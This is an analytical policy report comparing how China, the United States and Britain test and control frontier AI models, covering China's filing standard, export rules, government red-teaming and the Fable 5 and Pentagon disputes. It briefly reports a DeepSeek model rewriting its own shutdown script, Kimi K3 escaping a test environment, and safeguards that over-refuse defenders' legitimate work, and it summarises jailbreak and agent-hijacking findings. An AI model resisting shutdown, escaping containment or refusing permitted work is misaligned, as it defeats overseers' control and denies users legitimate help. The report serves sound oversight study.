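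Some critics argue that informal requests already amount to licensing. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued that the country had been under an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, without consistent rules or firm limits on state power (Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). On this view, labs face the delays of licensing without its usual published criteria, deadlines and appeals. That seems right for GPT-5.6. Officials could have put the request in writing, with their reasons and an end date, without losing much speed.

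OpenAI accepted the limits as a "short-term step" while the government worked out a repeatable process. Officials finished their framework in August, but the informal requests continued. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until it had made sure American systems were secure, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

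## How does China decide which AI services may open to the public?

A Chinese company that wants to open a chatbot to the public must file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The company can read the standard it has to meet, which OpenAI could not do when it launched GPT-5.6. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed this filing, according to the CAC's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

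The Chinese word for filing, bei'an, means putting something on record, and officials do not call the result a licence. But in practice a company must wait to be listed before it opens the service to the public, so filing works much like approval before release.

### Three procedures with similar names

English accounts often merge three procedures, all of which can end with a number from the authorities.

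The oldest requirement is algorithm filing, which comes from rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022. The algorithms covered include those that personalise a feed, rank search results or generate content, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026), a guide from the law firm Han Kun. The provider has to file if the service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability", which roughly means that people could use it to spread views or organise action. In January 2023, rules on synthetic text, voices and images extended the duty to companies that supply the technology to others.

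The generative AI service filing matters most for a new chatbot. It is based on the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the CAC and six other bodies issued in July 2023, and it covers the training data, the model's answers and the company's safeguards. Article 17 of the Measures requires both a safety assessment and an algorithm filing, which helps explain the confusion between the two procedures. The same chatbot may need to go through both.

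Registration is a lighter procedure for an application that directly uses a model already on the list. If a travel agency adds a filed model to its booking app, it registers the app with the CAC's local office and does not have to file the model again.

Both lists are growing quickly. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 748 filings and 435 registrations at the end of 2025. Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) reports 988 filings by the end of June. The first ten months of 2026 added 497 filings, more than the 446 added in all of 2025. Registrations more than doubled over the same period, to 955. These totals count services, most of which are far from the frontier.

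### One chatbot's route to the list

Imagine a company in Hangzhou that has trained its own model and wants to offer it to the public as a chatbot called Magpie.

The company first assesses the safety of its own service, and may run the tests itself or hire an outside agency. The method comes from *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document also known as TC260-003 and published by TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee. For each provision, the company records "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable", and supplies evidence or reasons. If it does the assessment itself, its legal representative, the manager responsible for the safety assessment and the person responsible for the legal part of the assessment must all sign the report.

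Failing to meet a provision does not automatically end a company's attempt to open its service to the public. The company can show that a different measure is just as safe, or explain how it plans to meet the requirement later. It then concludes overall that it has partially met the requirements, and officials decide how to respond.

The company next submits its documents through the local cyberspace office, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). These usually include the assessment report, the user agreement, the rules for people who label training data, the list of blocked keywords and the bank of test questions. The provincial office reviews them before the case goes to the central CAC.

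Officials also test the model themselves. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials had put batches of questions to models from companies including ByteDance, Alibaba and Moonshot. An employee of one Hangzhou company told the newspaper that the company's model had failed the first time for unclear reasons, so staff asked people at other companies what to change. The model passed on the second attempt.

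If the central CAC accepts the filing, it adds Magpie to its public list. The company must then display the model's name and filing number in a prominent place or on the product's details page.

That Hangzhou employee said the process had taken months, and firms that prepare filings also commonly quote several months. No official figure can confirm this, because the CAC's notices count completed filings but don't give application dates or the number refused. The 2022 algorithm rules give officials 30 working days once the papers are complete, but the Interim Measures set no deadline for generative services.

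Labs update their models far more often than that, so it matters whether a new version must repeat the process. The standards require the company to redo its own safety assessment after an important update, but do not mention a new filing. The CAC's notice for September and October reports 133 new filings and only one change to an existing entry. Unless the notices leave out some kinds of change, this means most upgrades reach the public without a formal amendment. Extending a service to a new kind of device can require one. Apple completed a filing in November to extend Apple Intelligence to tablets and laptops, according to a headline in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

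### What the tests measure

In 2025 China turned TC260-003 into a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China published it as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), and it took effect on 1 November that year. The T in its number means it is a recommended standard, but its introduction links it to filing and registration, so a company that wants a place on the list has good reason to follow it.

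Both documents list the same 31 risks in five groups. The company has to write a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with a minimum number for each risk:

| Group | Risks | Examples | Fewest questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content against "socialist core values" | 8 | Incitement to subvert state power, harm to the national image, pornography, false information | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health | 450 |
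| Commercial violations | 5 | Breach of copyright, disclosure of trade secrets | 100 |
| Violations of people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, loss of privacy | 140 |
| Failings in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers, for instance on medical matters | 40 |

These minimums add up to 1,130, so the company can distribute the other 870 questions as it likes. The 2025 version also requires the questions to cover every language the service supports, and images, audio and video if the service produces them.

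Two more banks contain at least 500 questions each. One has questions the model should refuse, which must cover the first two groups of risks. The other has questions the model should answer, including some on China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", and on gender and health. Because the model is also tested on questions it should answer, a company can't pass by training it to avoid every sensitive subject. The company has to update all three banks at least once a month.

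The standard also covers training data. If more than 5% of the material from a website or other source is illegal or "unhealthy", the company may not train on that source. The company also needs a list of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, to help filter the data.

The company tests random samples. Its staff read at least 4,000 items of training data, and software checks at least a tenth of all the data. People judge the model's answers to at least 1,000 questions from the main bank, and software judges its answers to at least 1,000. The 2024 version required separate software checks by keyword and by classifier, and the 2025 version combined them. For the refusal tests, the company draws at least 300 questions from each bank.

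Magpie's first results might look like this, where "clean" means free of the listed risks:

| Test | Result | Pass mark | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data read by people | 3,868 of 4,000 clean (96.7%) | At least 96% | Pass |
| Training data checked by software | 98.4% clean | At least 98% | Pass |
| Answers judged by people | 931 of 1,000 clean (93.1%) | At least 90% | Pass |
| Answers judged by software | 912 of 1,000 clean (91.2%) | At least 90% | Pass |
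| Questions it should refuse | 288 of 300 refused (96%) | At least 95% | Pass |
| Questions it should answer | 21 of 300 refused (7%) | At most 5% | Fail |

Magpie refuses too many permitted questions. Under the 2025 standard, failing one test makes the whole section on the model's output non-compliant, so the company retrains the model to answer more questions about history. The new version refuses only 12 of 300 permitted questions, or 4%, but its refusals of forbidden questions drop to 283 of 300, or 94.3%, so it fails that test instead. A third version refuses 286 of the forbidden questions and 14 of the permitted ones, and passes both tests.

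The company could also have passed by luck. A model that would refuse 93% of all the forbidden questions has roughly a one in ten chance of refusing at least 95% of a random sample of 300, and the standard does not limit the number of attempts. The company also writes the questions itself. A company that wants to game the self-assessment can therefore pass it easily, and officials' own tests are the more serious check.

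### Hacking, weapons and loss of control

The standard applies its 90% pass mark to the model's raw output, before any filter, and separately requires the company to screen what users type. The mark therefore doesn't mean that one in ten answers could reach users with a forbidden risk in it. This approach is sensible for risks such as insults or copied song lyrics.

This scoring method handles rare, catastrophic harms poorly. Suppose one of Magpie's thousand answers contained working instructions for a biological weapon. An assessor could probably count it as a danger to national security or to health, but it would lower the score by only a tenth of a percentage point, the same as a rude remark about someone's age. The tests also assess what the model writes in reply to a question, whereas the American and British institutes test models as agents too.

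TC260 did mention such dangers in 2024, when it told companies to pay close attention to long-term risks, to be careful with AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and to watch for its use in writing malware or creating biological or chemical weapons. This advice included no question bank or pass mark, and GB/T 45654 leaves it out. The standard does add a duty to inspect models for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. These inspections protect the service from attackers, but they don't measure how much the model could help someone carry out an attack.

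The published filing tests therefore do not cover severe misuse, and in this respect the 2025 text is weaker than the earlier version. The CAC does not publish its results, so officials may be running other tests in private.

Chinese labs have begun to address these risks on their own. On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a policy covering cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) reports that the company sorts its unreleased models into three risk tiers. Putting a model online and publishing its weights will require separate internal approvals, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). When deciding whether to publish the weights, DeepSeek will compare the model with the strongest one that people can already download and with the leading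 closed models.

About a week before DeepSeek's policy, Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that works on AI safety, found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's guardrails and 12% with them. The policy refers to a list of "red lines" that Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. But it is a company policy, so DeepSeek can change it or make exceptions without asking the CAC.

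### What a company can do without filing

The Interim Measures apply to services for the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there. A bank can give a model to its own staff without filing it, and a lab can train and test a frontier model for months before the CAC has any formal role. The procedure also does not cover services available only abroad.

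TC260 applied this limit when it defined a generative AI service as one provided to the public "within the People's Republic of China". The 2025 standard leaves those words out of its definition, but a recommended standard cannot by itself extend the Measures to foreign users.

The rules apply less clearly to downloadable weights. Both standards define a provider as someone who offers a service through an interactive interface, a programmable interface "etc.", so a lab that uploads a file for others to run arguably provides no service. The lab will usually file a chatbot based on the same model, but the listing covers the hosted service with its filters. People who download the weights get unfiltered output, including the risky answers that the 90% pass mark allows.

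The 2024 document partly closed this gap by requiring any company that built a public service on someone else's foundation model to use one already on file. A start-up could therefore download an unfiled model for research, but could not simply turn it into a chatbot for the Chinese public. GB/T 45654 does not repeat this rule, but only applications that use a filed model can still use the light registration procedure.

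### Registering a model before it goes abroad

Since October 2026, a different set of controls has applied to weights that leave the country. On 16 October, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The draft was open for comment until 15 November, but the Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) immediately required companies to register before exporting anything on it. They have to name the recipient and the destination, describe the technology and its use, and estimate its value.

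*DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) gives the proposed thresholds for large models, citing Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. A model would meet them if it took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, had more than 2 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), or ranked among the top ten in the world in ability. The first threshold matches the one in Biden's 2023 reporting rule. The third could cover a model that is small and cheap to train, and a model could drop out of the top ten as competitors improve. China would ban the export of any large model trained on what its law calls "core data", and restrict those trained on "important data" whatever their size.

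The filing tests do not measure hacking ability, but a draft revision of China's catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports does cover it. The draft would ban the export of AI technology for generating malicious code and restrict the export of technology that helps find software flaws, according to Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua. The commerce ministry's spokesperson said that such technology could be used against critical infrastructure and harm everyone's security if it reached malicious groups. An export ban would not keep it from criminals inside China.

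The ministry deliberately left most business unrestricted. Foreign customers may still use a restricted model through an app, a website or an API, the connection through which one program uses another. The ministry considers that no technology leaves China in such cases. Installing a restricted Chinese model on a foreign company's own computers, however, would count as an export. The US Commerce Department took the opposite view on remote use in its directive against Anthropic.

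The ministry promised automatic licences for open releases, so a company could in principle publish as soon as it had reported. Technology already in the public domain is exempt. The rule is generous, but it gives the state a formal role in open-weight releases that it did not have under the filing system. If officials later became worried about open models, they could stop making the licence automatic without creating a new procedure.

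DeepSeek and MiniMax were the first companies reported to have registered. Yuyuan Tantian announced this on 22 October, six days after the rule appeared, and said they had "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026), a Reuters report, described the registration as state approval and noted that neither company had immediately replied to questions. The ministry's announcement mentions only registration and lists no grounds for refusal, but as with bei'an, registering may in practice involve a government decision.

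### Direction without a published rule

Chinese officials also influence labs informally, though the public evidence is thin and often comes from unnamed people.

In the best-known case, the authorities encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend processors instead of Nvidia's after it released its R1 model in January 2025, according to three people cited in OODA Loop's *DeepSeek’s next AI model delayed by attempt to use Chinese chips*. DeepSeek tried to train its next model, R2, on Ascend chips, but persistent technical problems delayed the release, and it went back to Nvidia chips for training. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) also reports the encouragement and the delay. Officials wanted to reduce China's dependence on American hardware, and the delay was a side effect. They did not ask DeepSeek to postpone R2 and presumably did not want it to.

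A second case offers weaker evidence of government involvement. Before launching its next major model in early 2026, DeepSeek gave Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers several weeks to adapt their software to it, and gave Nvidia and AMD no early access. An analyst quoted in BusinessWorld, which carried the Reuters report, said this was likely part of a broader government strategy, but Reuters could not determine why DeepSeek did it. DeepSeek may simply have wanted its model to run well on the chips its Chinese customers could buy.

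In June and early July 2026, officials met with leading companies to discuss restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Three people told Reuters that Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai attended, and the discussions included unreleased models, according to China Economic Review's *Beijing weighing up curbing overseas access to top Chinese AI models* (2026). The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) adds that concern about American models such as Mythos had strengthened the push for controls. The meetings are the clearest sign that officials discuss particular releases with labs in advance, but no report shows that a company delayed a model because of them.

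The talks led towards a public rule. The October draft addressed the same worry but was milder than a general limit on foreign access, because it did not cover apps or APIs. But informal signals continued. The day after announcing the two registrations, Yuyuan Tantian wrote that internet users overseas were urging other Chinese open models to follow DeepSeek and MiniMax. A company could reasonably read that as advice from people close to the state.

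### Published criteria and political censorship

The main argument for the filing system is that companies can find out what it requires. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, notes that TC260-003 set a clear standard for the safety assessment in the Interim Measures. A start-up can build the question banks, run the sample tests and see whether it is likely to pass before it contacts an official. Companies also had a say in the rules, with DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and MiniMax among the organisations that drafted the 2025 standard. The growing list of filed services suggests that the procedure does not keep ordinary services off the market, although nobody outside the CAC knows how many companies gave up or never applied.

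Some of the criteria, such as those on privacy, copyright and discrimination, would be uncontroversial in most countries. Critics object mainly to the first group of risks. *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that the standards reflect the leadership's fear of AI output that the Communist Party finds objectionable.

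The tests require at least 400 questions on the eight risks under "socialist core values", but only 20 on harm to people's physical or mental health. The bank of questions a model must refuse has to cover politics and discrimination, but need not include any about poisons or malware. The model must also answer questions about China's political system, which pushes companies to train it to give acceptable answers. This is a more thorough form of censorship than silence, because a chatbot that evades a question at least shows users that the subject is sensitive.

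The system is also less predictable than the pass marks make it seem. Phrases such as harming "the national image" give officials wide discretion, and companies cannot see the questions officials will ask. CSET says the standards body often delays publishing standards. The authorities issued GB/T 45654 on 25 April 2025 but did not publish it online until 30 June, though companies still had four months before it took effect.

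## Does government involvement make safety testing better?

China's published filing tests barely cover hacking or weapons, the dangers American and British testers focus on. But the CAC can keep a service off the market, which neither CAISI nor UK AISI can do. Each system is better in some respects, so it is fairer to compare them on several points than to rank them overall.

### Six points of comparison

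Testers need deep access to a model, including versions without safeguards, and enough time to use it. They need expertise in the dangers they are looking for. They should be independent of the lab and of politicians who would prefer a particular result. If they find a serious problem, somebody must be able to make the lab act. They should publish enough for other experts to check their work.

| | United States (CAISI and the NSA) | Britain (UK AISI) | China (CAC) |
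|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of access | Good: labs often supply models with safeguards reduced or removed | Good: labs have supplied unprotected versions and internal documents | Unclear: officials question the model, but may not see it without filters |
| Time | Up to 30 days for models that are good at hacking; otherwise unpublished | Unpublished, though some tests start during development | No deadline; companies commonly report months |
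| Expertise | Strong: classified knowledge at the NSA, and a small, skilled staff at CAISI | Strong: a larger staff with links to British intelligence | Detailed tests of content, but no published tests of hacking or weapons |
| Independence | Weak: CAISI needs the labs' consent and reportedly answers informally to the White House | Moderate: it needs the labs' consent, and its government wants their investment | Weak: companies test themselves first, and officials enforce political rules |
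| Power to make the lab act | None at CAISI; the Commerce Department has used export controls | None | Strong: a public service must wait for its listing |
| Publication | Reports on Chinese models, hardly any on American ones | Some results, partly through the labs' own system cards | The standard and the list of services, but no results |

The ratings are rough because much of the evidence is secret. They also don't show a division within the American system. CAISI has the agreements with the labs, the NSA has the classified knowledge, and the commerce secretary has the power to restrict exports, so good work by one of them helps only if the others use it.

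The British institute's main advantage over CAISI is its size. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The Associated Press put the funding ratio at eight to one, probably because it left out a $10 million loan that CAISI is spending over two years. But Transformer notes that many people in Washington rate CAISI's technical staff among the best in the government. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, is CAISI's head of AI safety.

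UK AISI also has closer ties to the rest of its government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. These ties give the institute influence that it doesn't have by law, but they also bring it closer to politicians, and a tester should keep some distance from them.

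### What government testers have found

The clearest American success involved ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses websites and carries out tasks for its user. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in it. An attacker who combined them with a way of hijacking the agent could have taken over the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

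CAISI needed expertise in both conventional software security and jailbreaking to find this attack. A conventional security specialist might have found the software flaws without seeing how to get past the AI-based protections, and a jailbreaking specialist might never have looked for the flaws. A government institute that borrows people from several agencies is well placed to combine these skills, although a private security firm could also hire both kinds of specialist.

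OpenAI credited the British institute with more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The company responded with engineering fixes, changes to how it enforced its policies and further training of its classifiers. Anthropic reported the same month that it had redesigned its safeguards because a government team found a universal jailbreak.

The labs chose which cases to describe, and each one ends with a fix. The cases are still good evidence that government testers find serious flaws the labs had missed. They are weaker evidence that only a government could have found those flaws, because nobody has compared government and private teams on the same model with the same access and time.

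UK AISI's own figures suggest that safeguards have improved. In December 2025 it reported that it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, but that finding them was taking longer. Its experts needed about 10 minutes to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, for a model released six months later. That is still only about a day's work for a determined expert. Government tests probably contributed to the improvement, but the labs were also strengthening their safeguards for their own reasons, and the figures don't show how much each contributed.

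The balance between the two institutes may have shifted since then. According to Transformer, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 both list several weaknesses that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have found less, since it has a third of UK AISI's staff. It may also have reported its findings confidentially, since some of its work is classified, or the labs may not have credited it. CAISI did still affect what labs built. In June 2026 it rejected Anthropic's first repairs to Fable 5, and the company had to improve them.

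### How much access is worth

The joint British and American test of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026 shows how much results depend on testers' access to a model. NIST explains that the testers turned off the system-level safeguards on closed American models so that refusals would not hide what those models could do. They had no such arrangement for Kimi K3, and they ran only some of their tests on it because of how it was hosted.

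Their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability therefore came from a single benchmark and was less certain than the estimates for other models. Carnegie Mellon University created the benchmark, ExploitBench, which contains 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. A model receives a flaw and tries to turn it into a working attack. The most serious attacks let the attacker run any code on the target. The most capable American models achieved this for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it for none.

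In another test, each model attacked a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a way in, so a well-run company's network would be harder to break into.

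That single success shows why testers need time as well as access. If Kimi K3 really completes the attack one time in ten, testers who made only three attempts would have had a 73% chance (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) of seeing it fail every time. They might have reported that it could not complete the attack.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so leaving them in place probably had little effect on the test results. Testing a well-protected American model the same way could badly underestimate what someone who stole the weights could do with it. Testers need versions without safeguards to avoid this error, which is the strongest practical argument for agreements with labs. But labs supply those versions only by choice, and depending on that choice is the institutes' greatest weakness.

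After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic promised computing power and technical staff for government tests, but this help could make that weakness worse. CAISI could use both, given its budget, but it would then rely on Anthropic for the model, some of the computers and help running the tests.

### Fable 5: thousands of hours and a narrow bypass

American, British and private testers spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. In the month before launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the safeguards. But two days after the launch, Amazon's chief executive told officials about a way around them.

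Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which only get into its safety margin, from narrow ones, which unlock a specific dangerous behaviour, and from universal ones. It classed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June as minor, including Amazon's. These jailbreaks don't show that the testing was worthless, because the testers were mainly looking for other kinds.

A team searching for a universal jailbreak may well pass over a prompt that gets the model to do routine bug-finding, since other models will do the same work without any trick. Amazon's discovery is therefore consistent with the testers' result. But it shows that a long search for one kind of failure gives little assurance about another kind, and that nobody had decided before the launch which failures would justify withdrawing the model.

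A failed search for a universal jailbreak also does not prove that none exists. Suppose that skilled testers find such jailbreaks at random, at a rate of *r* per hour of work. The chance of finding none in *T* hours is then e^(−*rT*), which falls to 5% when *rT* is about 3. After *T* hours without finding one, testers can therefore be reasonably confident only that the rate is below about 3/*T*.

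If the testers had spent 3,000 hours, for example, the true rate could still be as high as one jailbreak per 1,000 hours. At that rate, attackers who put in 50,000 hours of equally skilled work might find 50. They would probably find fewer, because official testers often know how the safeguards work and should be faster than strangers, but attackers also try ideas that the testers never had. A universal jailbreak for Fable 5 would therefore probably take a lot of work to find, which is a real achievement, but one may still exist.

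CAISI's description of the safeguards as "extraordinarily strong" deserves similar care. It is the best-known official verdict on Fable 5, but it reached the public through Anthropic, the company whose safeguards it praised. It came without the number of attempts, the success rate or a description of the test, all of which the institutes had published for OpenAI's o1 in 2024. The verdict may be accurate, but outsiders have no CAISI report to compare it with.

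CAISI's tests also had little influence on the recall, according to Transformer. The publication reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown and that its director, Chris Fall, was briefed on what the model could do, but that the White House chief of staff, the treasury secretary, several business leaders and David Sacks had more influence on the decision. On this account, more hours of testing would not have prevented the dispute in June, because the people who made the decision were not relying on the tests.

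In an August letter (U.S. Senate, 2026), five Democratic senators asked the administration how it would in future distinguish between isolated jailbreaks, flaws that a lab can repair, and abilities that create an unacceptable risk. They also asked it to treat labs with comparable models the same way. Clear answers before a launch would improve testing more than another thousand hours of attacks would, because testers would know which results to look for and labs would know what those results meant.

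### Safeguards that block too much

If government testers report only the attacks that get through, labs have a reason to keep tightening their safeguards, and no official tells them when those safeguards block too much legitimate use. A filter that blocked every question about computers would pass such a test. Amazon's bypass led to a stricter filter, which also blocked more ordinary programming work.

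Safeguards that refuse too much can harm security directly. The senators pointed to the company whose network OpenAI's models had broken into in July. Its staff had to use a Chinese model to investigate the break-in because American models refused too much of the work. A safeguard has partly failed if it sends the victims of an attack to a foreign competitor, even if it never helps an attacker.

China's filing standard enforces censorship, but in principle it handles excessive refusals better, because a model also fails if it refuses too many permitted questions. CAISI and UK AISI could do something similar by testing models on legitimate requests from defenders, such as finding a flaw in their own code, and reporting how many each model refuses. A lab would then have to show that a new filter stopped attackers without blocking too many defenders.

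### Thirty days and a focus on hacking

Whether the executive order's 30 days are long enough depends on what officials need to do. For comparison, NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covered general ability, hacking, biological safeguards and resistance to jailbreaks. CAISI completed it on 8 July, 22 days after Z.ai released the Chinese open-weight model on 16 June.

A standard set of tests therefore fits into 30 days, at least for a model that CAISI can download and run. Repairs are harder to fit in. Anthropic and the government took 18 days to resolve the Fable 5 dispute, including one round of changes that officials rejected. If an assessment took as long as GLM-5.2's and the repairs took as long as Fable 5's, the whole process would last 40 days. Some of the 18 days were spent negotiating, so a less contentious process might be quicker, and officials could continue testing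 while the partners have the model. But a lab that has already announced a launch date will be reluctant to change its safeguards on day 25.

The order's focus on hacking is a bigger problem than its time limit. It gives the government early access to models only because of hacking, although the government can also test for chemical and biological dangers. CAISI's own agreements are broader, as is its recent work. It found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models used for comparison. In October 2026 the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark for chemical risks and its first produced in partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

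A test of hacking ability can also miss bad behaviour that involves hacking. The July assessment measured how well Kimi K3 could attack a network when told to. During a third party's tests in August, the same model escaped a test environment and reached the open internet, according to Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The researcher who reported the escape said the model pursued goals "by any means necessary". OpenAI's models had done something similar in July, without being told to attack anyone.

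A model's ability and its tendency to misuse that ability need separate tests. A highly capable model that stays within its instructions may be safer to release than a weaker one that does not, yet the order's threshold would cover only the more capable model. To test for misuse, testers would have to watch what a model does when it gets stuck on a harmless task and a forbidden shortcut is available. No published part of the order requires this, though the classified benchmark might include it.

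### The halt to CAISI's public reports

On 9 June 2026, the day Anthropic launched Fable 5, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while they implemented the new executive order. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the Journal's report. CAISI was to keep testing and share its results within the government. Some officials thought the order gave other agencies a job CAISI already did.

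The Journal relied on unnamed sources, and a White House spokeswoman replied only that many agencies contributed to the president's plans for AI. But members of both parties took the report seriously. On 26 June Ted Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". In August Khanna asked the commerce secretary to justify the block. He also asked why the department had removed material about CAISI's agreements with labs from its website. Transformer says the department did this in May without explanation.

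If the instruction covered all model reviews, it did not last. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, 38 days after the Journal's report, and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 six days later. An assessment of another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, followed. On 24 November the centre asked for comments by 22 February on a draft of NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which gives guidance on measuring how much a model adds to what people can already do.

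CAISI has not published a report devoted to an American model since its test of o1 in December 2024. It had already gone 18 months without one by the time of the June instruction, so the instruction cannot have started the gap, but it may have helped prolong it. No official has announced that American models are again open to public review.

The other gap, on Chinese models, is more surprising. The administration's own AI Action Plan told CAISI to examine these models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results as appropriate. Khanna cites reports that the centre no longer publishes these findings. The key findings on GLM-5.2 are consistent with his complaint, since they cover ability, safeguards and security but not censorship. He received no public explanation. The usual reason for secrecy is that publishing could help someone carry out an attack, which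 hardly applies to descriptions of a chatbot's propaganda.

### Classified expertise and outside scrutiny

The best argument for closer government involvement is that intelligence agencies know things that labs do not know and cannot buy. The NSA can compare what a model does with the methods foreign hackers actually use, and can judge whether a new technique would get past real defences. Budd, who wanted CAISI to keep publishing, called the NSA's expertise critical to dealing with the models' risks.

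The same secrecy makes mistakes harder to catch. Readers could notice the conflicting official scores for o1 because both documents were public. If the NSA made a similar mistake in a classified score, it could wrongly label a model as dangerous or let a dangerous one through, and the lab might never see enough of the test to object.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, and that nobody outside the agency checks its work. Liu suggests bringing in government-funded research centres that work under long-term contracts, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already have secure buildings and staff who can work on classified projects, and they take no money from AI labs.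 The agencies would still make the final decision.

This would take some time, and the order allows little. The centres also depend on the Defense Department for much of their work, so they would be more independent of the labs than of the government. They could still catch a badly designed test or a mistaken score, which no outsider can do now. The proposal would not help the public, which would have to trust both the original assessment and the centres' review without seeing either.

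Much of the work does not need to be secret. The assessment of Kimi K3 describes the tests and gives the scores with their uncertainty, without explaining how to attack anything. It even includes results for the best American models with their safeguards turned off, although the main findings combine these into averages. CAISI could publish the same kind of figures for each American model once it is on sale, and keep the methods of attack in the classified version.

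## How much independence do labs keep?

Although government testers need the labs' consent, labs depend on the government's goodwill. As a result, a lab can lose the freedom to decide when to release a model, to restrict what customers do with it, and to speak openly about the government's conduct.

American labs still usually make the release decision. But OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 when the White House asked, and export controls took the decision away from Anthropic for 18 days. Chinese labs have less freedom, because they must wait for the CAC's listing and sometimes receive direction from officials. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about the other two kinds of independence.

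### Two limits on military use

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed, and the facts it sets out are largely undisputed.

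Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser terms than it gave ordinary customers, allowing uses such as offensive hacking. It ruled out only mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, roughly the use of weapons that choose and attack people by themselves. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical way to enforce these limits, which existed only in the contract.

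In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses" on a new platform. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous killing. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

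Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a "supply-chain risk", or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Lin found these threats hard to reconcile, because the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential.

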